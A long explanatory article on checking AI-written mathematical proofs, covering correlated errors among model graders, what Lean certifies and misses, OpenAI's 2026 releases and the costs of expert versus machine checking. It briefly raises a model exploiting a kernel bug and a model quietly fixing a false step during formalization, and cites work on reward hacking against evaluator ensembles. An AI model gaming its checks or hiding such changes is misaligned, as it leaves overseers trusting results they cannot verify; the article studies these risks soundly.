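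In one *QEDBench* example, model graders from three different companies missed the same error in a proof. The task was to prove a theorem about cutting networks into pieces, which holds for both finite and infinite networks, but GPT-5 Pro's proof assumed that the network was finite. The human grader took off points for this, while GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro all gave the proof full marks.

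People failed 659 of the 1,000 proofs in Grayzel's data. The published results imply that the three cheap graders passed about 120, 63 and 183 of these. If their mistakes were independent, all three would have passed the same proof only about 3 times (659 × 0.18 × 0.10 × 0.28), but they did so 45 times. Of those 45 proofs, 32 had human scores of 4 or 5, and some of the human grades may be wrong. People gave the other 13 proofs 3 points or fewer, and that is still about four times as many as expected if the mistakes were independent.

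Several studies have also tested whether model graders favor proofs by models from their own family. In mathematics the effect appears to be small. *QEDBench* estimated it at between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, after controlling for the quality of the proof and the strictness of the grader. Grayzel found slight favoritism when one DeepSeek model graded another's proofs, but the sample was too small to confirm it. A grader without this bias could still miss the same false steps as other graders.

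Adding more graders helps only with mistakes that they don't share. Suppose three graders each wrongly pass 10 flawed proofs, and every pair has 5 of these mistakes in common. If all three pass the same 5, a rule that requires unanimous acceptance lets 5 flawed proofs through. If each pair instead shares a different 5, the rule lets none through. Comparing the graders two at a time can't distinguish these cases. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites another study's proof that pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the judges are wrong together. The paper itself shows that, without further assumptions, the judges' scores alone can't identify an error that they all share.

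Comparing a panel of model graders with human labels can help reveal errors the models share, but the models may not be wrong when they all disagree with a human. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which covers general writing and health advice, suggests that model judges sometimes make the same apparent errors because they all apply the written criterion literally and the human label departs from it. A mathematician would have to read the disputed proofs to tell which side is wrong. Proofs that both the panel and the human grader accepted also need checking, because they may contain mistakes that all the graders missed.

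## What a machine-checked proof settles and what it leaves to people

A proof assistant such as Lean, which OpenAI uses for its formal proofs, rejects even false steps that fool every grader. This removes errors of reasoning almost completely. People still have to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the original, and models that draft formal statements often get this wrong.

### How Lean checks a proof

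The claim that any whole number added to itself gives an even number takes a few lines:

```lean
def IsEven (m : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k : Nat, m = 2 * k

theorem double_even (n : Nat) : IsEven (n + n) :=
  ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number m as even if there is a natural number k with m = 2k. The next line is the formal statement, and the last is a proof term, which must contain the evidence needed to prove the statement. Here, that evidence is a number k and a proof that n + n = 2k. The term uses n as k and proves the equation by swapping the two sides of a theorem from Lean's library, 2 × n = n + n.

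A small program called the kernel then checks the term against the statement. It replaces "IsEven (n + n)" with its definition, confirms that n is a natural number, looks up what the library theorem proves about n, and checks that the reversed equation is the one it needs. Everything matches, so it accepts the proof. If the term had used n + 1 as the number, the required equation would have been n + n = 2(n + 1). The library theorem doesn't prove that, so the kernel would have rejected the term.

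People write long proofs using commands called tactics, which search for proof terms, rather than writing out the terms by hand. Increasingly, they have language models write the tactics. The kernel checks the finished term however it was produced, so a faulty tactic or a model's mistake can waste time but can't get an invalid inference accepted.

Lean also settles most arguments about gaps. An author can't write "the other cases are similar" without supplying a proof for each case, and an attempt to prove the false claim that n² − 1 is a multiple of 3 for every n above 2 would fail at the multiples of 3.

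### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel has no access to the theorem the author had in mind. If the definition above had said m = 1 * k by mistake, every number would count as even, and Lean would accept a proof that 7 is even.

A missing hypothesis can do similar damage. The exercise about n⁴ + 4ⁿ comes down to showing that the value is never prime when n is greater than 1. Suppose someone formalizes it, forgets the condition on n, and asks a model to prove or refute the result. The model can answer with this:

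```lean
theorem refuted : ¬ ∀ n : Nat, ¬ Nat.Prime (n^4 + 4^n) :=
  fun h => h 1 (by norm_num)
```

The proof takes n = 1, where the value is 5, and it is valid. But anyone who sees only that Lean accepted a refutation will conclude that a true textbook result is false. Dropping a hypothesis makes a general claim harder to prove and easier to refute, so this mistake is most dangerous when the result is a counterexample. By Leech and colleagues' count, 78 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October 2026 release were of that kind. Adding a hypothesis has the opposite effect. If no number can meet all the conditions, any conclusion about such numbers is a theorem.

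Lean's conventions can also change what a statement means. No real number x satisfies 1/x = 0, yet Lean accepts this:

```lean
theorem reciprocal_zero : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics, defines division by zero to give zero. This doesn't make Lean inconsistent, because the library's theorem that x/x = 1 requires a proof that x isn't zero. But a person who formalizes a question about fractions has to add the condition x ≠ 0. Subtraction can mislead in a similar way, since 2 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers. A mathematician who doesn't know these conventions could approve a formal statement because its symbols match those in the paper.

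### How often formal statements need correcting

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalTCS*, measured how much people correct formal mathematics drafted by a model. They took one central theorem from each of 143 papers accepted at leading theoretical computer science conferences in 2025 and 2026. Five experts who had published at such conferences wrote a summary of each result in under 36 words (the core claim) and a self-contained version of the theorem in ordinary language. The model GPT-5.6 Sol drafted a blueprint that split the proof into small parts, and then the Lean proof. The experts compared the drafts with the paper and revised them.

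| Item | Experts agreed | Drafts needing substantive revision |
|---|---|---|
| Core claim | 86% | – |
| Theorem in ordinary language | 90% | – |
| Blueprint of the proof | – | 24% |
| Formal statement | – | 31% |
| Formal proof | 93% | 15% |
| Proof sketch in ordinary language | – | 13% |

Experts had to revise formal statements about twice as often as formal proofs. This is expected, because Lean rejects most bad proofs before a person sees them but accepts a well-typed statement even if it is about something other than what was intended. The drafting instructions also required the model to clear all of Lean's type errors first, so most of the 31% presumably concerned meaning.

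The experts behind the 93% figure reviewed proofs that Lean could check, so their disagreements were probably about whether the formal version matched the paper, and seldom about whether the inferences held. The agreement figures are also probably too high, because all five experts belonged to the research team and had settled shared standards on pilot papers before starting. Even so, they disagreed about one core claim in seven, which shows that people can differ over what a paper's main result is before anyone writes any Lean.

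Wang and colleagues also tested whether models could write the formal statement without help. The best, Claude Opus 5, succeeded on 11.2% of the theorems. Given a correct formal statement, it found a proof within eight attempts for 28.7%. Developers have released stronger models since, but in this test writing the formal statement was harder than proving it, and most people outside this field would guess the opposite for research theorems.

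A program scored the statements by trying to prove that the model's version implied the experts' version and the reverse. This automates the check of fidelity, but only where people have already written a trusted formal statement. If the program can't find a proof that two equivalent statements are equivalent, it marks a good answer wrong, so the 11.2% may be too low. It can also mark a wrong answer right, because any two theorems imply each other: one can ignore the assumption and prove the conclusion from scratch. The check can therefore distinguish between true statements only if the program is too weak to prove research theorems by itself.

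### Axioms and software

Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof with the keyword "sorry", which produces a warning, or declare any statement as a new axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Both are legitimate while a proof is in progress, but in a finished proof they mean that part of the theorem is assumed, not proved.

Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, and a built-in command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, so extra ones are easy to find. Wang and colleagues' automatic check treats warnings as errors, compares the axioms with an approved list and replays the proof in a fresh copy of the kernel. It also bans a shortcut called native_decide, which relies on compiled code that the kernel doesn't check.

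A person still has to decide which axioms to approve. If a proof relies on a famous theorem that nobody has formalized, the author may add that theorem as an axiom. The certificate then depends on the theorem being true and on the author having stated it correctly. A mathematician has to judge both, as a referee would with an ordinary citation.

The kernel could have a bug. This is a reasonable worry, but the risk is small because the kernel is short enough for people to study closely, and programmers have written independent checkers that can read the same proof terms. A false proof would pass both programs only if each had a bug that the proof triggered, either by accident or because a model had found it. By the best available estimate, a single human grader misjudges at least 5% of competition proofs.

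Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems divides the work in the same way. Its organizers review each new problem before adding it, and a program checks submitted solutions.

### The October 2026 release

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that people prepared the manuscripts with the model that had found the arguments, and that the model then formalized every argument. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the manuscripts total 249 pages, which a few specialists could read in a reasonable time.

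The release of 6 October was about seventy times as large, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, but not everything in it came with a Lean proof. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised formalizations of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. The 42% that Leech and colleagues reported is a share of the manuscripts, although they list it beside the number of problems. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarizing a report in The Verge, gives the underlying figures as 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts. (The 719 is presumably the original 722 minus three that OpenAI withdrew.) Several manuscripts can concern one problem, so we can't tell from this share how many of the 372 problems have a checked solution.

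Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. The kernel can't accept a step with the wrong sign, so the failed argument presumably had no complete formal proof. The case also shows that an error can spread quickly when a model builds on its own unpublished work. The release's solution to Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, is 62 pages long and depends on two other new results from the same release.

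The three withdrawals and 14 repairs affected about 2% of the manuscripts. This is a minimum for the share with errors, because nobody can read 722 research papers in four days. Formal proofs matter more at this scale than they would for ten papers. The model attempted about 4,000 problems. Suppose it wrote a convincing wrong proof for each of the roughly 3,600 it didn't solve, and informal checks let through 1% of those. About 36 false results would then have been published alongside the 372. The kernel would have stopped all of them if the formal statements were right.

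When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the Lean code stated the theorems claimed in the papers. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, quotes a 12 November post from the Xena Project, a blog about Lean. According to the post, 290 OpenAI theorems came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code neither stated nor proved the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, without restrictions. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. The blog calls that corollary an impressive achievement in itself, but it isn't the conjecture.

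The post points out that OpenAI never claimed the code covered every headline result, and suggests that the company released some formalizations before they were finished, which seems a fair reading. A reader would be mistaken to assume a paper has been checked because it comes with a folder of Lean code. The 290 and the earlier 300 may not cover the same set of papers, since OpenAI had described its 300 as formalized main results and intended to keep adding code.

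For other results, it is easy to settle whether the formal statement matches the claim. One 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. According to Leech and colleagues, the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function, and someone outside OpenAI has replicated the check. A specialist who reads those nine lines carefully can be more confident in this theorem than one who spends a month on the paper. Machine checking best suits problems whose concepts are already in Mathlib. When a formal statement needs pages of new definitions, a reader has to check every one, because an error in any of them can change the theorem.

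Machine-checked proofs still often cover only part of a result. Six OpenAI papers dated 4 December describe four-dimensional spaces that have the topology of a sphere but a different smooth structure, which determines what counts as a smooth curve or function. One such space is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many such spaces, but readers have to rely on the written arguments for that claim.

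### The written proof and the formal proof

Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that people often confuse. In the first, a model is given a correctly formalized theorem and a written proof, and must produce any proof of the theorem that Lean accepts. In the second, it must translate the whole text faithfully, including every definition and argument. Success at the first, easier task doesn't show that the written proof is correct, because the model can change the argument.

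Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. This mismatch doesn't cast doubt on a theorem whose formal statement is faithful, since the Lean proof still proves it. But it matters to people who study the paper to learn why the theorem holds, and to anyone who wants to label written proofs. A team that marked a model's written proof "correct" because Lean had accepted a formal version could be rewarding a false step that the model had fixed, without saying so, while translating the proof.

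Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in every case. They measure difficulty by how many successive limits an algorithm would need to reach the right answer. The halting problem needs one, since a program can start with the answer "never halts" and change it if the computation stops. For ambiguous mathematical text, no finite number is enough. The result concerns arbitrary texts, so it rules out a perfect translator but gives little indication of how often a good one will fail on an ordinary paper, where people can ask the author what a sentence means. The mismatches that Bastounis and colleagues document in real translations are better evidence that people need to check them.

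### Certainty and understanding

A few weeks before the October release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they object that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Famous problems were useful landmarks because solving one used to require new ideas, which mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false verdicts will replace that process.

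Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that mathematicians have changed their ideas of understanding and valid proof before, as when they accepted computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. On this view, mathematicians may have to work together to interpret an AI's proof, as they already do with some human ones.

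The classification is a good precedent for trusting a proof that no individual has read in full, but a weaker one for trusting a proof that nobody understands, because many people understood parts of the classification while writing it.

Formal certainty can help with understanding, because a mathematician who knows that a theorem is true can skip the search for errors that occupied First Proof's referees and look for the idea behind the proof. For example, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen presumes that an OpenAI model's proof of a theorem about games whose players share quantum entanglement is correct, partly because there is supposed to be a Lean formalization. Yuen had proved a weak version of the theorem in 2016 and left the strong version, which the model proved, open. Yuen expects to need time to digest the new proof, but could already see that it starts where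 the 2016 paper stopped and uses techniques that specialists in neighboring fields probably know. Yuen found the summary of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque".

The danger is that mathematicians have less reason to read a proof once a machine has certified it. They have long learned new methods partly by checking each other's proofs, and a certified theorem can be used without anyone doing so. Nobody has measured whether this is happening, and the first large batches of certified proofs are only months old.

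A Lean proof doesn't show whether a theorem was worth proving. Wang and colleagues had AI agents propose new results in theoretical computer science. One agent checked that each claim compiled as a formal statement, and another discarded claims that seemed unoriginal. Of the 64 claims that passed, 6 survived review by human experts and a final proof check. The experts rejected most of the others because they were already known or added too little that was new.

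## What expert checking costs beside automatic checking

After Lean verifies a proof, experts still have to read the formal statement and judge the value of the result. Their time is still expensive, while writing and checking mathematics by machine has become cheaper, so expert time now makes up most of the cost of checking.

### The price of a step label

Liang and colleagues spent about $50,000 and two months labeling MathDebugger, which has 4,000 questions and 2,000 answers. If that sum covers all 6,000 items, each cost about $8 to label. But they report it when describing how they labeled the questions, and if it doesn't cover the answers, each question cost about $12.50. Both figures are for labeling a whole question or answer, not a single step.

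The annotators hired by Pandit and colleagues spent more than 500 hours on Hard2Verify's 1,860 steps, and advertised pay shows roughly what that time costs. Outlier, which recruits contractors in collaboration with Scale AI, offers up to $50 an hour for mathematics work that includes evaluating step-by-step reasoning. xAI's *Tutor* (2026), a job posting from March, offered $45 to $75 an hour for competition mathematics. The recruiting company Mercor sets its rates by seniority, with $60 to $85 an hour in *Mathematics PhD Student / Postdoc / Recent Graduate* and $90 to $150 an hour, for 8 to 20 hours a week, in *Mathematics Expert*.

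At $60 to $85 an hour, Hard2Verify's 500 hours cost $30,000 to $42,500, or $16 to $23 per step. The analyst firm Sacra estimates that contractors receive 60–70% of what Mercor's clients spend, and with the same markup Hard2Verify would have cost $43,000 to $71,000. Pandit and colleagues used a different company, so this is only an estimate. Even without the markup, one step of an olympiad proof costs more than a whole MathDebugger item, because the annotator must understand a difficult argument before judging any line, and reviewers then go over each label three times.

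The labeler took 278 seconds to rate the 20! solution from *PRM800K*. At $50 an hour, that is $3.86, or 55 cents for each of the seven ratings, about a thirtieth to a fortieth of the Hard2Verify price. This is only one example, but the dataset's format includes a time for every solution, so readers can calculate the average.

### The price of a referee's verdict

In First Proof's second round, in June 2026, 30 referees spent two days checking 39 solutions, which is 60 person-days, or about 1.5 per solution. An eight-hour day at Mercor's expert rate costs $720 to $1,200, so the referees' time would cost $1,100 to $1,800 per solution and $43,000 to $72,000 in total.

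These figures estimate what the time was worth, not what First Proof paid. Abouzaid and colleagues describe the payment to each referee as "modest research funding". The estimate also leaves out travel, the editors' work and the work of the experts who had refereed the human solutions beforehand.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten answers cost $117 to produce, or about $12 each, so judging an answer cost roughly 95 to 160 times as much as producing it. The other systems cost more to run, but all four systems together cost $9,116, far less than the referees' time. The table gives the computing costs for the two rounds, as published by Abouzaid and colleagues and by First Proof. For June, "correct" means the editors asked for at most minor revisions.

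| Round and system | Computing cost | Answers | Correct | Computing cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | $117 | 10 | 5 | $23 |
| June: ProofCouncil | $3,186 | 9 | 6 | $531 |
| June: UCLA system | $4,799 | 10 | 5 | $960 |
| June: Momus | $1,014 | 10 | 1 | $1,014 |
| October: GPT-6 Astra | $36 | 10 | 7 | $5 |
| October: ProofCouncil | $1,888 | 10 | 9 | $210 |
| October: Humanize | About $2,000 | 10 | 0 | – |

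In four months the price of a run fell by about 70% for OpenAI's model and 40% for ProofCouncil, while both solved more problems. Referees' time hardly changed. In October, thirty referees spent two days on 45 submissions, or about 1.3 person-days per submission, worth $960 to $1,600. At that rate, Humanize's ten failed answers took about 13 person-days to check, and Siege, Anthropic's entry, saved the referees nearly seven by declining five problems.

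ProofCouncil spent $1,945, or 61% of its June bill, on the three problems it failed, including $951 on problem 4, where no system made substantial progress. It spent under $100 each on most of the problems it solved, but $712 on one of them. An unusually large bill is therefore weak evidence that a system was stuck, and referees could get that evidence at no extra cost.

### The price of a machine's verdict

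Model graders are by far the cheapest judges. At May 2026 prices, Grayzel paid $0.0016 to grade an olympiad proof with GPT-OSS-120B, $0.035 with Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default setting and $0.162 with Claude Opus 4.7. A person paid $60 an hour earns 16 cents in about ten seconds. With its reasoning set to high, Gemini cost four times as much but agreed with the human verdicts exactly as often. But these graders had a reference solution to compare against, which a referee of new research doesn't have.

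The price of formalization is harder to estimate because it fell quickly during 2026 and because projects count different things. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, had about 30,000 agents, each an instance of Claude 4.5 Opus, translate a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages into Lean in a week. They estimate the cost at $100,000, which is $200 a page or $300 for each of the 340 main theorems and definitions. The estimate depends on how much text the system could reuse at a discount, which their logs didn't record. Without reuse, it would have cost $430,000.

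Gloeckle and colleagues think the machine's cost of $100,000 matches or undercuts the salaries of a human team doing the same work, so people would presumably cost at least $200 a page. They expected to cut the machine's cost by a factor of 3 to 10 without a better model, since about half of the input went to agents that the system had abandoned after restarts.

Later projects suggest that they were right about the direction:

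| Date (2026) | Project | What it formalized | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gloeckle and colleagues | A 500-page textbook | About $200 a page |
| June | *Beyond the Library* (2026) | Separate problems | About $5 per problem |
| September | Anthropic | Fermat's Last Theorem | 6 billion output tokens |
| November | Bai and colleagues | 20 research papers (411 pages) | 2.2 billion tokens |

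In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) formalized papers on mathematical optimization using about 5.4 million tokens a page, compared with roughly 167 million a page for the textbook. At the average price Gloeckle and colleagues paid, about $1.20 per million tokens, a page would cost about $6.50 and a paper about $130. These costs are guesses because the two projects used different models with different prices. Bai and colleagues had also built a library of background results beforehand, and their token count excludes a final stage that tidied the proofs.

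Fermat's Last Theorem is an example of how much it can cost to formalize the background a proof needs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents took 11 days and proved the 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician held a five-year grant for the same task. At the $25 per million output tokens that Gloeckle and colleagues paid, the output alone would cost $150,000. If input added as large a share as it did for the textbook, the total would exceed $1 million. Anthropic used an internal model, so its cost may have been quite different. In a smaller test, its researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. The theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of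 three primes.

Formalizing a paper is cheap only after someone has formalized the mathematics it relies on. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that modern research rests on the equivalent of 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks. At $100,000 each, formalizing them all would cost $100 million to $1 billion, though the price has probably fallen considerably since March.

People's time then becomes the larger cost again. Four experts, two per paper, checked Bai and colleagues' formal statements and found that 21 of the 494 didn't match the source, although everything compiled. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per statement, the check takes about eight hours per paper. That costs $740 to $1,240 at Mercor's expert rate, compared with perhaps $130 for the machine. A reader who cares only about a paper's main theorem needs much less checking.

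### Which check is cheapest

A check is worth its price if it prevents errors that would cost more, which suggests a simple way to compare the options:

total cost = cost of checking + (chance of a missed error × cost of that error)

The chance of a missed error is the share of proofs that are flawed multiplied by the share of flawed proofs that the check lets through. Take a ten-page research proof from a source that is wrong 30% of the time, as GPT-6 Astra was in October, and make the following assumptions:

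- A model screen costs $1 and lets 38% of flawed proofs through. The 38% is the best result on research proofs, at a 5% rate of false rejections, in Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*.
- Referees cost $1,500 and let 10% through. The 10% is a guess.
- A formal proof costs $200 a page at the March price or $6.50 at the rough November price, plus $240 for an expert to spend two hours on the statement. It lets 1% through, also a guess, because the expert may approve a wrong statement.

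| Check | Cost of checking | Total if an error costs $100 | Total if it costs $10,000 | Total if it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $30 | $3,000 | $300,000 |
| Model screen | $1 | $12 | $1,140 | $114,000 |
| Referees | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,800 | $31,500 |
| Screen, then referees | $1,170 | $1,170 | $1,280 | $12,600 |
| Formal proof, March price | $2,240 | $2,240 | $2,270 | $5,240 |
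| Formal proof, November price | $305 | $305 | $335 | $3,300 |

One wrong label among thousands in a training set might do $100 of damage, so a referee would not be worth hiring to prevent it. Screening the labels with a model is clearly the best choice, unless the model misses the same kind of error every time.

An error costs around $10,000 if a mathematician spends two weeks building on a false lemma. If formalization isn't possible, it pays to screen the proofs and send those that pass to referees once an error costs more than about $11,400. The screen saves money because referees see only 78% of the proofs, and either the screen or a referee can catch a flawed proof.

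At the March price, a formal proof becomes the cheapest option when an error costs more than about $127,000, for example because many later results depend on the theorem. At the November price, it is cheaper than the screen and referees together whatever an error costs, and cheaper than the screen alone once an error costs more than about $2,700. Even if every failed attempt means paying for referees after all, formalizing first costs less than screening and refereeing as long as at least about 42% of attempts succeed. Bai and colleagues formalized all 20 of their papers, but in one field and with a library prepared for it.

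Two of the table's simplifications make the screen look better than it is. Nie and colleagues' 62% rejection rate for bad proofs comes with the loss of up to 5% of good ones. If losing a correct proof costs $10,000, a 5% loss adds $350 per submission, slightly more than the screen saves in referees' time. Referees also probably have more trouble catching the errors that get past the screen, since the errors that models miss tend to be subtle, but the table assumes they catch them as easily as any others.

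### When good proofs are rare

The case for screening is strongest when most of the candidates are wrong. Nie and colleagues give a formula for the number of proofs that experts must review to find one valid proof:

reviews per valid proof = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − s))

Here p is the share of candidates that are valid, r is the share of invalid candidates that the screen rejects, and s is the share of valid candidates that it rejects by mistake. If one candidate in ten is valid, experts without a screen review ten proofs for each valid one. Having a weak model judge each proof repeatedly and counting its votes rejected 36% of invalid research proofs at a 5% false-rejection rate, which reduces the number of reviews per valid proof to 7.1. Nie and colleagues' own method rejected 62% at the same false-rejection rate, which reduces it to 4.6. At $1,500 per review, their method lowers the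 cost of finding one valid proof from $15,000 to $6,900. When 70% of candidates are valid, it only reduces the number of reviews from 1.4 to 1.2.

Their method uses one model to propose possible errors, first in the whole proof and then in smaller and smaller parts, and another to decide whether each proposed error is real and serious. The second task is easier because the model has a specific claim to test. The researchers used weaker models to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker to solve. They set the cutoff for rejection using proofs with known verdicts, so anyone applying the method to a new field would first need some such proofs.

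### What only a referee can do

Automatic checks can't settle some questions. Problem 9 in First Proof's June round required a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain coefficients, which means describing a set of objects that the coefficients count. Lean could confirm that a proposed set has the right size, but a mathematician has to decide whether the description is an interpretation or just restates the original formula. A formal certificate for problem 2 would not have revealed that some answers copied a published argument without credit.

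Lean also can't check a proof when the field's definitions aren't in its library and nobody can agree on how to write them down. Then a referee is the only check available, and screening with a language model can only reduce the number of proofs waiting for one.

### The load on mathematicians and journals

Cheap proofs shift work onto the people who read them. In October, an answer from GPT-6 Astra cost $3.60 and took more than a day of experts' time to judge. The effort of writing a proof used to discourage people from submitting bad ones, though never completely. According to Anthropic, 621 incorrect proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem appeared within a year after a prize of 100,000 gold marks was announced in 1908.

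OpenAI's October release was larger and much better. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate its computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, or $37,000 to $372,000 for the 372 problems. Refereeing all 722 manuscripts at June's rate of 1.5 person-days each would take about 1,100 person-days, or five years of one mathematician's working time, worth $800,000 to $1.3 million. This refereeing estimate is probably too low, because First Proof limited solutions to 12 pages, while the paper on the zeta function has 199.

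Nie and colleagues cite the mathematician Henry Cohn's warning that producing AI solutions without verifying them can irresponsibly shift substantial work onto the research community. Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organizers, told Scientific American that grading an AI solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". First Proof's referees received some funding and met in one place to finish in two days. Reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American.

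Journals were already short of referees' time before language models began writing proofs, and Gloeckle and colleagues call the shortage a "refereeing crisis". Formal proofs could spare referees the line-by-line checking, so that they would only need to read the main statements and judge the paper's interest. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the community effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, expects the new tools to reduce referees' work and to make it possible to check mathematics written by language models. He says this checking is currently "typically an extremely costly human-led process".

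### Whether AI can pay for its own checking

There is a serious argument that this problem will go away on its own. Machines already do much of the checking, and they are getting cheaper while experts' pay is not falling. Anthropic says Claude formalized many of its recent results while still working out the proofs, and the company expects formal proofs to accompany write-ups routinely. If finding a proof costs a few hundred dollars and formalizing it costs about the same, the developer can do both for less than one referee's time is worth.

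First Proof's October results support a version of this argument that doesn't need Lean. ProofCouncil spent $1,888, much of it on having models check one another, and got nine answers right, while a single query per problem to GPT-6 Astra got seven right for $36. If reviewing an answer costs c dollars, the total cost per correct answer, including the referees, is:

GPT-6 Astra: (36 + 10c) / 7

ProofCouncil: (1,888 + 10c) / 9

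The two systems cost the same per correct proof when c, the cost of an expert review, is about $645. At the estimated $960 to $1,600 per review, ProofCouncil produces correct proofs more cheaply, even though its computing bill is 52 times as large. Ten problems are too few to fix the break-even point precisely, but every wrong answer that a system catches before submission saves a day or more of an expert's time.

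The weakness in the argument is that the developer pays for the computing and somebody else pays for the refereeing. A company that ignores the referees' time can get seven correct proofs for $36 and has little reason to spend another $1,852 on two more. Developers' own checks have also missed errors. Nie and colleagues ran their method on 11 OpenAI preprints and report that, in every one, it found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked.

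First Proof penalizes wrong answers, which discourages developers from submitting carelessly. A journal could similarly ask for a formal proof whenever the theorem can be stated with existing definitions. That would move most of the checking cost to the author, which seems fair for a company that submits hundreds of papers but would be much harder on a mathematician without a computing budget. *AIProver* (2026), which describes a formalization agent built on an open-weight model, describes the resources behind the Fermat proof as beyond ordinary budgets and predicts that frontier models will remain the most expensive for the foreseeable future. Mohammed Abouzaid of First Proof worries that grant proposals will need large budget lines for buying tokens from technology companies.
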